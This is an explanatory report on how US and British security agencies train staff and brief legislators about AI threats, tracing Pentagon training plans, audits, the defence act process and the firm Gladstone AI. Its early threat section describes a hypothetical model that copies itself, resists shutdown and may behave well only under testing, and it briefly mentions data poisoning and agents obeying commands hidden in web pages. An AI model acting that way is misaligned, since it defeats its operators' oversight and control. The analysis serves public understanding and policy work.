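# How security agencies train staff and inform legislators about AI threats, and what outside safety researchers contribute

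## The agencies, the threats and the ways to reach legislators

Defence and security agencies in the United States and Britain teach their staff about threats that involve artificial intelligence (AI), judge how serious those threats are, and tell legislators what they find. People outside government do part of this work, including academics, small firms, campaign groups and staff of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outside safety researchers are those among them who study the dangers of advanced AI.

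The Pentagon has had an AI strategy since 2018, and the eight cases below run from the education plans that followed it to the bills before Congress in late 2026. The same three questions apply to each case: who taught whom, on what evidence, and with what effect on the law. The effect on the law is usually the hardest to establish, because a briefing may not have caused the bill that followed it, and legislators seldom explain which conversation changed their minds. The evidence can also be hard to assess, since some of it is secret and some comes from companies with products to sell.

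### Four kinds of threat

AI can harm a country's security in four main ways. Attackers can misuse a model, steal a model, or attack the AI systems that an agency relies on, and the people who run a system can lose control of it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses hypothetical emergencies involving misuse, theft and loss of control to examine how well the US government would notice and respond to each.

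Their example of misuse is a biological weapon. A company releases a model to the public with safeguards, users bypass the safeguards, and the model helps them develop the weapon. The size of the danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats what a library book contains provides very little uplift.

An attacker might target an agency's own AI through its training data. For example, someone who adds doctored images to the training data for a target-recognition system could teach it to overlook one type of vehicle. Security specialists call this data poisoning. The National Security Agency (NSA), on its page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines security for AI systems as protecting them "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A system trained on poisoned data learns the wrong thing,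 and one that leaks secrets to a clever questioner reveals the wrong thing.

Theft concerns the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or supervision. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a foreign actor steals the weights. They urged the government to ensure that weights are protected before sufficiently capable systems exist, because a theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond afterwards.

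Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In the 2024 scenario, a company under pressure from rivals lets a new model do much of its AI research. Progress speeds up, the model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown, and the company's evaluators cannot tell whether its good behaviour in tests will last. Wasil and colleagues claimed only that this scenario was plausible, and they listed the assumptions behind it. One is that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task on their own over many steps.

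National security officials in that story have heard of the idea but rank it below China and misuse. The ranking is understandable because security agencies already watch human adversaries, and misuse, sabotage and theft each involve one, whereas loss of control may begin inside a friendly company with nobody intending harm.

### The agencies and their new names

Several of the American bodies changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same technology. Giella also found both terms side by side on departments' websites. Most of the laws, letters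 and reports in this history use the older names.

- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense (DOD), runs the armed forces. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) supplies AI tools to the forces, including the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders. The office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, as recorded in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).
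- The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and promotes good practice among defence contractors and national security bodies. In May 2025 the NSA center issued joint advice on protecting the data that trains AI systems.
- The Department of Homeland Security deals with terrorism, borders and disasters inside the United States.
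- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which belongs to Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential services defend themselves.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now has the name CAISSI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026 to testing before release, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
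- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. Its name until February 2025 was the AI Safety Institute. NIST lists joint work between AISI and its American counterpart, including a joint exercise on a model before its release.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises government, business and the public on cyberattacks. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

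Responsibilities are less clearly divided than such a list suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Pentagon had no finished guidance on its components' roles in AI. Pentagon officials agreed to write some, but were still working on it in August 2026 and expected to finish by April 2027. Meanwhile, an August 2025 Pentagon memo moved the CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the office's name change, its website listed only two leaders and spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven.

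Coordination across the government has a similar gap, because the White House left CISA out of the AI task force it set up under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. At the time, CISA was rebuilding after staff cuts and reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

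### Training to use AI and training about its threats

In official plans, "AI training" often covers two different things. Training for use teaches people to use AI in their work, while training on threats teaches them how AI, or an attack on it, could do harm. A supply officer learning to draft orders with a chatbot is getting the first kind. The second kind would cover how an enemy might tamper with that chatbot, or what a hostile group could do with a similar one. Some lessons fall in between, such as a warning not to paste secret papers into a public chatbot.

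The distinction matters because official plans mostly promote the use of AI. The CDAO's stated job is to get AI tools to the forces "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America, and the 2025 memo that moved the office gave faster adoption as its purpose. Congress has also encouraged use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, described a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2026 about "sandboxes", computing environments isolated from live systems where staff of any skill level can try AI tools. They praised its attention to training, by which they meant practice that makes people comfortable with the tools. The act covers data poisoning and insider threats in a separate provision on security standards for AI systems and the contractors who supply them.

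In 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked for more training, briefings and hearings specifically on the dangers of AI. They added that besides technical talent, the government needed people who can model threats, or work out who could do what harm and by what steps, and people who can forecast what the next models will be able to do. An excellent machine-learning engineer may never have practised either skill. The number of employees who have completed an AI course is therefore weak evidence of readiness for a threat unless the reader also knows what the course taught.

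### How legislators learn of threats

The most visible way to reach legislators is the public hearing, where witnesses answer a committee's questions. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Wasil and colleagues cited his testimony the next year as a reason to prepare. Amodei had a stake in the issue, but his forecast is public and dated, so anyone can check whether it was right.

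In classified briefings, officials can show legislators secret evidence, but the legislators cannot repeat it in debate or ask an independent expert whether it is sound. Congress sometimes asks for both unclassified and classified reports. Basumallik and colleagues explained that, under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify its oversight committees in an unclassified document when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and may attach a classified annex. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee hears secret evidence, while ordinary select committees take most of theirs in public.

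Congress can also require a report, either in the text of a law, with a deadline, or in the report that a committee publishes alongside a bill. Instructions in a committee report are not legally binding, but according to a Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* on how to read the defence act, officials generally treat them as orders. The GAO audit of Pentagon AI began with a request in the House committee's report on the act for fiscal 2021. GAO delivered a sensitive version in February 2022 and a public one in March, without the material that the Pentagon considered sensitive. Members can also write to GAO directly. Five members of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote in August 2026 to request a study of the CISA staff cuts because Congress knew too little about them, as Geller (2026) reported in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*.

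Much of the daily contact between agencies and legislators goes through legislators' staff. Aides read the reports, prepare the questions and draft much of the legislation, so persuading an aide is often the larger part of persuading a legislator. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense to request a staff-level briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for a new committee on advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues thought that steady interest from even one or a few members could keep such a project a high priority for the department. They also noted that the law did not require the Pentagon to announce whether the committee had met.

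Outside briefings need no statute or security clearance. A researcher, company or campaign group asks for a meeting, and a legislator or aide agrees. There is usually no oath, no transcript and no official present to object. Outsiders can use these meetings to raise subjects that agencies have neglected. But most of them have no access to secret intelligence and argue from published tests, forecasts and invented scenarios, which a busy listener may find hard to tell apart.

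### The yearly defence act

When any of this leads to a change in American law, Congress often makes the change through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act sets defence policy and authorises spending, though separate bills provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961.

That record is the main reason the act carries so much AI policy. Most bills fail, so when a measure is unlikely to pass alone, its sponsors look to attach it to a bill that will. Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. They expected the next act to attract perhaps even more, since few other bills are available to carry them in an election year. Congress did the same with earlier technology policy, using the fiscal 2019 act to shut the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE out of government purchasing.

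The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the process describes the usual calendar. The President sends Congress a budget request around the first Monday in February, and the Pentagon often sends proposals for legislation with it. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then hold hearings with civilian and military leaders. By late April or May, each committee is ready for markup, the meetings at which members debate a draft and vote on amendments. Subcommittees go first, then the full committee. The Senate committee holds most of its markup in closed session, so outsiders may not see its text until markup is over.

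Each chamber then takes up its own version. The House has sometimes allowed hundreds of floor amendments and passed many in batches. The Senate has sometimes considered more than a hundred, and may need 60 votes to end debate. A researcher with an idea for a provision therefore has several chances to find a sponsor, in committee or on the floor.

Both chambers must pass identical text, so in the last stage a small group drawn mainly from the two committees traditionally settles the differences in a conference. Members can debate the resulting report but cannot amend it. Negotiators can drop a provision that has won a vote in one chamber, or add text that neither chamber has debated. In 2025 supporters of a measure to override state AI laws tried to put it in the act, but it was dropped shortly before passage.

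The chambers can also reach agreement without a formal conference. In December 2026, the agreed text for fiscal 2027 came out as a new House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included divisions on intelligence, the State Department, water projects and forests. The bill was 4,110 pages long, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee released it on December 8, the day before the House Rules Committee was due to consider it. At that point the Senate still wanted to put it in a larger package with a government funding bill.

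## How the Pentagon trains its workforce on AI, 2018 to 2026

A workforce with AI skills was one of four priorities in the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. Over the next eight years, the department wrote an education plan, tried it on a small group of staff, created job categories for AI work, and began requiring large numbers of people to take short AI courses. Most of this training was about using AI. The clearest instruction to teach staff about AI threats came in December 2025, when Congress ordered the Pentagon to add AI to its cybersecurity training.

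### The 2020 education strategy

In section 256 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to write a strategy for teaching service members "in relevant occupational fields" about AI, with a curriculum and a plan for carrying it out. The curriculum had to cover nine subjects: the design of AI systems, software coding, possible military uses, the effect on strategy and doctrine, machine learning and neural networks, ethics, bias, weaknesses in the technology, and "opportunities and risks". Several of these deal with what can go wrong, but none mentions an enemy who uses AI or attacks AI systems.

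In September 2020, the Joint AI Center, then the Department of Defense's main AI office, responded to Congress's request with the *DoD AI Education Strategy*. The law covered service members in relevant fields, but the planners also included reservists, civilian employees and people in every career field, because technical and non-technical staff would have to work together on AI tools.

The Pentagon could not match what companies paid for top AI specialists, so it had to train its existing staff, and it could not train them all at once. It planned to start with senior leaders, because they could change policy and move money, and then train the mixed teams of managers, data scientists, engineers and designers who deliver new AI tools. Many technicians would wait until the department had computing platforms for them to work on, and ordinary users would learn about each tool when they received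 it.

That order makes sense for training staff to use AI, because a clerk who takes a course two years before getting the tool will have forgotten most of it. It suits training on threats much less well, because an enemy can send the clerk a convincing AI-written message whether or not the clerk's office has any AI. The planners built the schedule around their stated priority, which was to "accelerate the delivery of AI capabilities at scale".

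They also sorted the whole workforce into six groups, or "archetypes", according to what each person would have to do with AI.

| Group | Members | What they should be able to do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals and senior executives | Set a direction for AI, recognise possible uses and decide how to apply it ethically |
| Drive AI | Managers who buy AI tools or run AI projects | Choose a team, judge which uses fit their organisation's strategy, and lead a project |
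| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, testers and data scientists | Pick a suitable technique, build the tool and make it work on a large scale |
| Embed AI | Technicians who work beside users in the field | Prepare data and fix problems on the spot |
| Facilitate AI | Product owners, interface designers and other technical staff | Pass on what users need and make a system's output clear |
| Employ AI | Everyone else who uses AI at work | Interpret a tool's output, use the tool competently and recognise future uses |

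Employ AI was the largest group, with more than 100,000 service members and more than 100,000 civilians. Lead AI had fewer than 1,000 officers and at most 10,000 civilians. The planners used these rough figures mainly to decide how to teach each group. They did not change the existing system of military specialties and civilian job grades.

Each group would study some of eight topics, at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. The topics were foundational concepts, AI applications, data management and visualisation, responsible AI, AI delivery, AI enablement, mathematics and statistics, and software development. No topic had security or threats in its name. The planners put bias and technical weaknesses under AI applications, and risks under foundational concepts, so a teacher could have covered attacks on AI under those topics.

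The Department of Defense listed three intended results of the training for each group, eighteen in all. Five mention ethics, but none mentions an adversary, an attack on an AI system or somebody else's harmful use of AI. Some staff would still have learned about failure, since test engineers had to understand how AI systems break down and ordinary users had to know how to spot questionable output. Engineers who install AI systems had to understand the systems' constraints, such as security.

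The department planned to have private industry supply nearly all the teaching material and to write its own only on subjects specific to defence, such as the responsible use of AI in military work. This would keep courses up to date without a large staff of course writers. The drawback is that commercial training suits commercial customers, few of whom need to learn how a hostile intelligence service might tamper with a targeting system. The planners interviewed industry experts on teaching digital skills, but the organisations they listed as consulted were all government bodies, including the NSA.

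Buying training from industry has remained common. A 2025 Marine Corps notice, *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions*, directed Marines and civilians to courses on the commercial platforms Skillsoft and Percipio. Private firms, including Gladstone AI, have also taught officials about the dangers of AI.

The first trial, an intensive course for 84 staff who buy equipment or decide what the forces need, was due to begin in October 2020. It would cover AI technologies, how to write requirements for them and how to buy them. Buyers were a sensible choice because the department can use a contract to require a supplier to protect its training data. But the trial was very small. Planners estimated that there were at least 21,000 acquisition managers alone, so it would reach at most one in 250 of them. The department planned trials with other priority groups in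 fiscal 2021 and a wider programme from fiscal 2022, at a pace that would depend on how many trained people each part of the department said it needed.

### The search for the AI workforce

Many parts of the department did not know how many AI workers they needed because they had not settled who counted as one. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in the defence act for fiscal 2019, concluded that the Pentagon's lack of AI talent was one of the greatest obstacles to the country being "AI-ready" by 2025, as GAO later recounted. For the Pentagon, being AI-ready meant having shared digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce and modern business methods that use AI, a standard it could arguably meet without teaching anyone to recognise poisoned data.

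In the report on its defence bill for fiscal 2022, the House Armed Services Committee then asked GAO to examine the AI workforce. This audit ran from January 2022 to December 2023 and was separate from the 2022 audit of the department's AI strategy and the roles of its components. GAO staff read laws, plans and personnel rules. They also interviewed officials from across the department, including all five military services and six organisations that do AI work, such as the NSA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology.

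GAO chose the six partly because others had praised their use of AI, so its findings are not statistically representative of the whole department. Less advanced offices may have been doing worse. GAO examined whether the Pentagon could plan for its AI staff but did not test what those staff knew.

Its main finding was that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. The department normally counts a workforce by defining precisely who belongs to it, then coding those people or posts in its personnel databases. It had done this for the staff who buy weapons and supplies, after Congress passed a law about them in 1990. For AI it had neither an agreed definition nor codes, so it could not say which posts required AI skills, what state the workforce was in or how many more people it would need.

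Job titles did little to identify the Pentagon's AI workers, because people in many occupations do AI work. In late 2021 and early 2022, the Joint AI Center surveyed civilians who said they did such work, and 93 replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan and improve operations. Others were computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists, so a search for "AI" in job titles would miss many of them. The survey can't be used to estimate the size of the workforce, because the sample was small and its members had identified themselves.

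The lack of a definition had also held up planning. In September 2021 the center interviewed officials from 16 defence organisations, and 11 of the organisations gave the missing definition as a reason for not having started an AI workforce strategy. Some organisations used their own methods to identify staff with AI skills. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, could search personnel records for AI-related words. The Air Force created six markers for enlisted personnel with training or experience in AI. An Army laboratory tracked three areas of competence that covered most of its AI staff. These methods could help a manager find someone for a project, but they did not produce a department-wide count.

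While the Joint AI Center still existed, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a shortcut for marking which of the AI archetypes each Pentagon post belonged to. Every post already carried a two-digit function code, and many of those codes were out of date or little used. CSET's *The DODs Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* recommended reusing them to record the archetypes, which would have tied the personnel records directly to the groups in the education plan.

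The Pentagon chose to create new job categories. It held eight focus groups with specialists from 14 organisations, and in September 2022 it added five AI "work roles" to its framework for the cyber workforce. A work role describes the tasks a person does and the skills they require, whatever the person's job title. GAO listed the five:

- AI and machine learning specialist
- AI test and evaluation specialist
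- AI risk and ethics specialist
- AI adoption specialist
- AI innovation leader

More than one of the roles involves risk. The machine learning specialist's 21 tasks, for example, include choosing ways to measure AI risks. Each role also has a three-digit code, but the code is useful only once someone attaches it to posts in the databases. The Pentagon had not done that by the time of the audit. It also had not decided which qualifications each role required or which tasks were essential, and it had not finished updating its workforce rules. The CDAO, which had absorbed the Joint AI Center in 2022, had told other offices that they might have to help, but had not assigned them the work or set a timetable.

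CDAO officials said they wanted to wait for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which defines occupations for the whole federal government. A 2020 law required OPM to create an AI occupation, or update an existing one, by June 2022. OPM decided that AI work was spread over too many jobs for a single occupation to be useful, and began writing guidance for agencies on classifying AI posts. GAO did not think the Pentagon needed to wait. OPM expected to finish the guidance in 2023, while the Pentagon thought updating its own rules could take until January 2025.

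GAO recommended that the CDAO assign the remaining work and set a timetable for it. A third recommendation concerned the department's personnel plan, which did not mention the faster adoption of AI that its wider strategy called for. Officials also used the terms "innovation workforce" and "digital workforce" for groups that included AI staff, but had not defined either term.

The Pentagon partly agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations. It objected that GAO had confused work roles with occupations, but GAO said the department did not explain how. GAO kept the recommendations and removed its examples of specific steps so that the department could decide what remained to be done.

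In August 2024 the Pentagon sent GAO a plan to code the AI work roles by September 2026, though it said it needed more money to carry out that recommendation in full. It expected to finish assigning responsibilities by the end of March 2027. GAO had received nothing further when it last updated its public record in September 2025. It listed the first two recommendations as open. It listed the third as partly addressed because a newer personnel plan supported AI recruitment but still used inconsistent terms.

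The renamed Super Intelligence Office is now responsible for the work. An anonymous source told Vincent in November 2026 that several senior posts there were vacant. Until the coding is complete, the department will have trouble targeting advanced threat training at the people who build, test and run its AI systems. It can still give everybody the same short course, which is largely what it did in 2026.

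### AI in cybersecurity training

Cybersecurity offered an easier way to reach everyone, because the Pentagon already had mandatory cybersecurity training for its military and civilian staff. Section 1515 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense, through the department's chief information officer, to add to that training "content related to the unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence". The deadline is December 18, 2026, one year after the act became law. The section's full text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

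The phrase "the use of artificial intelligence" could mean an enemy's use, such as writing deceptive emails in large numbers or searching software for flaws. It could also mean the Pentagon's own use, such as pasting sensitive text into a chatbot or relying on an AI agent that follows commands hidden in a web page. A good course would cover both, but a few new slides might be enough to comply, because Congress set no minimum length, required no test and asked for no report on the result.

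Section 1515 also does not cover all AI threats. It requires lessons on loss of control, or on the use of AI to make biological weapons, only where these create a cybersecurity problem. An agent that breaks out of a test environment into another computer system would probably count as one. Even so, section 1515 was a clearer instruction to teach about danger than section 256 had been six years earlier, and it reached far more people than a specialist course could.

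Cybersecurity specialists are getting a separate AI training requirement. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's organisation, told a conference on November 17, 2026 that training for all of the Pentagon's cybersecurity roles would include AI. The department had 79 such roles, up from 76 a year before. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, Vincent (2026) pointed out that adversaries were using AI to scout networks, find unknown software flaws and deceive people on a larger scale.

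Gorak's announcement leaves unclear how much of the training will cover those threats. A network defender could learn to use AI to search records for intruders, or learn how intruders use AI to hide, and most defenders need both. The change also applies only to specialists, so it would not satisfy section 1515 unless the Pentagon also revised the general course.

Staff shortages limit what this training can achieve, because better courses don't fill vacancies. Gorak said the department was short of 24,000 cybersecurity people out of a total of about 240,000. Graham (2026) reports part of the department's response in *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*. In September, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called for the Pentagon to use more technology and make much more effective use of its skilled people.

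The Pentagon is also changing how it hires. Gorak told the conference that a candidate's education and years of experience mattered less than whether the person could "do the job today". Candidates will take a test of everything their role requires. It will run in a cyber range, a simulated network where people can practise attack and defence without harming real systems, and the time limit will be so short that they will need AI to finish. In 2020 the planners had ruled out large-scale hiring of AI experts because companies paid too much for the Pentagon to compete. A practical test may find able people without impressive credentials, but it will not raise the Pentagon's pay.

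Unlike a course certificate, the test would also give the department direct evidence of skill. Its value for defence against AI threats will depend on the exercises. Repairing a network quickly with AI would show that a candidate can use the tool, but examiners would have to tamper with the tool to learn whether the candidate would notice.

### The courses of 2026

Most of the department's staff do not work in cybersecurity. Their AI training in 2026 was closely tied to GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials promised every employee free training in how to use it, according to the Military Officers Association of America's article *Pentagon Taps Google Gemini, Launches New Site to Boost AI Use*.

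The site disrupted the 2020 training plan, under which most staff would learn an AI application's strengths and limits when their office received it. A general chatbot reaches everyone at about the same time, and each person can use it for something different. No short lesson can cover all those uses, so the services have taught general habits instead.

The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order dated May 8, required all active-duty and reserve Marines to take a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by December 31, 2026. Recruits who join later have 12 months from the end of their entry-level training to complete it. Civilian employees are "highly encouraged" to take it.

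At the start of the order, the Marine Corps warned that an adversary might exploit AI more effectively than the Marines do, but the description of the course does not mention threats. It lists key concepts, practical applications and examples of use, mainly ways in which AI can help Marines make decisions and carry out missions. The course aims to build awareness rather than technical expertise, and to give Marines an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools".

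Major Hector Infante, a spokesman, told Marine Corps Times by email that the course uses interviews with experts on policy and operations and includes "responsible use considerations" (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026). Responsible use might well cover secrecy and false answers. But if it took up a third of the course, which would be a generous share, a Marine would spend 15 minutes on it, and probably only part of that time would concern deliberate attacks.

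The practical exercise is one place where a warning belongs. The course links to GenAI.mil, which at the time of the order required a government computer and identity card. A Marine who takes the course on a personal phone or laptop can do the exercise with a commercial chatbot instead. The order contains no instruction about what a Marine must not type into the chatbot, though the course itself may cover this.

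The Marine Corps planned to offer longer intermediate and advanced courses in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It said the whole series would supplement existing courses and highlight how Marines use AI to work faster. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026) described the order as part of a wider push across the Marines and the Pentagon to speed up the adoption of AI for combat and office work.

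An Army course called AI 201 has a similar emphasis. It teaches seven skills, according to *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own news service. One is delegation, in which soldiers break a task into parts, decide which parts AI can handle and which a person should do without it, and then work out where in the process AI belongs, if anywhere. The instructors warned against treating AI as the solution to everything but urged soldiers to make a habit of using it.

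There is a reasonable case for teaching this way. People who use a chatbot every day see it make mistakes, and someone who has caught it inventing a regulation will probably check the next one it cites. Learning to delegate also teaches caution, since a soldier has to consider whether AI should do a task at all. A force that avoided AI out of fear could lose to one that used it well, a danger the Marine Corps put at the start of its order.

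Staff learn much less about sabotage from experience. An attacker who poisons a model's training data can leave it working normally except in the few cases that matter to the attacker. A soldier might use such a model for months without seeing anything wrong, and come to trust it more as a result. The same is true of an adversary's own AI, which staff may never knowingly encounter. Staff need separate lessons on these dangers, but the published descriptions of the Marine and Army courses mention them briefly or not at all.

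Responsible use also depends on supervision after training, and the Pentagon has few people for that. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to another GAO review, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Attendance and learning

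In 2020 the Department of Defense chose twelve measures to find out whether its AI courses worked. Five counted enrolment, completion and the parts of the department taking part. Three tracked the delivery of AI tools and whether graduates went on to work with AI. Of the other four, two measured how satisfied participants and their organisations were, one recorded the cost per person, and only one measured learning directly, by comparing participants' assessment scores before and after the programme.

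That comparison was the most useful of the twelve, because it can separate what a course taught from what people already knew. It would be simple to apply to training on threats. Staff could try to pick out the tampered items in a set of messages, documents and AI outputs before the course, then do the same with a new set afterwards. A third set some months later would show how much they had retained.

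Under the Marine order's simpler approach, the personnel system records when Marines finish the basic course so that their units can track completion. By January 2027 the Marine Corps should know how many have taken the course. But the order does not mention a test or any way to check whether Marines have become motivated to experiment, which is the order's stated goal.

The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, has proposed an AI workforce plan that would give everyone basic AI literacy. People who hold or want AI jobs would have to prove their skills, whereas completing a course used to be enough. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* also described a separate career path that would let AI experts be promoted without becoming managers. Checking skills in AI jobs first is sensible because mistakes there can affect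 many users, but most staff work outside those jobs and would not face the same check.

At the end of 2026, the Pentagon was still preparing a department-wide minimum for AI training. Its 2020 strategy had included a shared introductory course for ordinary users, called "AI 101". In *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, Graham (2026) reported on December 7 that the new training would be "very basic" but required, according to Rebecca Morgan, who directs the training academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on the requirements. Intelligence and security trainers may cover threats more fully than the services have, because protecting secrets from hostile states is already part of their work.

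## Gladstone AI: a private firm that trained officials and advised Congress

Gladstone AI is a small company in Alexandria, Virginia, that teaches American security officials about advanced AI and sells them AI software. Mark Beall, one of its three founders, came from the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, where he led the design of the department's AI education strategy, according to *Mark Beall*, his staff biography at the Thunderbird School of Global Management. That strategy mainly covered how to use AI. His co-founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wanted officials to learn how AI could go wrong.

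In February 2024 the three gave the State Department a plan for controlling advanced AI, and that June the firm took its case to Congress. Some of the plan's milder proposals now exist in some form, but the White House has since taken the opposite approach on chips and open models.

### Briefings before ChatGPT

The Harris brothers had run an AI company backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for start-ups. They told VentureBeat that their worries began with GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI built in 2019 and 2020. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and could do much more, which suggested to them that developers could keep improving models by making them bigger, and that very powerful systems might arrive soon. They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, then left their company. They spent the next 12 months studying AI safety and briefing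 senior defence and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain.

About a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the brothers were running courses for senior American officials on language models, other generative AI, and the risk that later systems could become weapons or escape control. In June 2022, the Pentagon held its own three-day course for about two dozen senior leaders, which the Naval Postgraduate School described as covering technical basics, practical implications and ethics. *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in HigherGov's directory of federal contractors, dates Gladstone's founding to October 2021, while VentureBeat gives 2022.

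The brothers found it easier to meet with officials than to get them to act. They recalled in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that many officials agreed the risks were significant but thought another team or department should deal with them.

Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, has given the firm much more credit, calling it "instrumental in bringing DHS leadership up to speed on advanced AI" and saying it had helped prepare the department well before ChatGPT. The quotation comes from a press release Gladstone AI (2024) issued to promote its guide for Congress, so the firm chose which former official to quote.

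Independent accounts broadly confirm that Gladstone trained officials, but they don't show what the officials learned or whether they later did anything differently. TIME described Gladstone as a four-person company that runs technical briefings for government employees, but relied on the brothers for its account of the early briefings. Contract data also suggest that Gladstone is a training business. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC* lists three Air Force awards worth about $1.3 million in total and gives computer training as the company's main business code.

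The brothers' recollections of how officials reacted don't quite match. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker would take clear warnings seriously, and that opinion polarised afterwards. In an online comment in 2025, Edouard Harris wrote that in 2023 you would have been lucky to find one believer in an office "among a phalanx of skeptics". He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gladstone defines as AI that can outperform humans in all economically and strategically important fields. The polarisation may explain some of the difference. Officials also find it easier to agree with a briefing about a distant danger than to put the word "extinction" in a government document.

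### The State Department report

In late 2021 the brothers found an office that saw AI risk as its responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The bureau deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and has a mandate to work with other agencies on emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed it. In October 2022, TIME reported, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided.

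A firm that explains a problem to an agency and then bids to study it has an advantage over its competitors, though Gladstone may have had few in 2022. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders had seen no other source of technical advice on AI risk that was independent of both big technology companies and ideological groups.

In November 2023, the firm submitted a background study, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). The action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), followed on February 26, 2024, and became public on March 11. The plan describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people, including officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of cloud computing companies and AI safety organisations, and contacts at the frontier labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO,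 in *Avoiding extinction*, that the team had also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations.

The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). The commission shows that one bureau wanted the analysis, but not that anybody in government accepted the conclusions.

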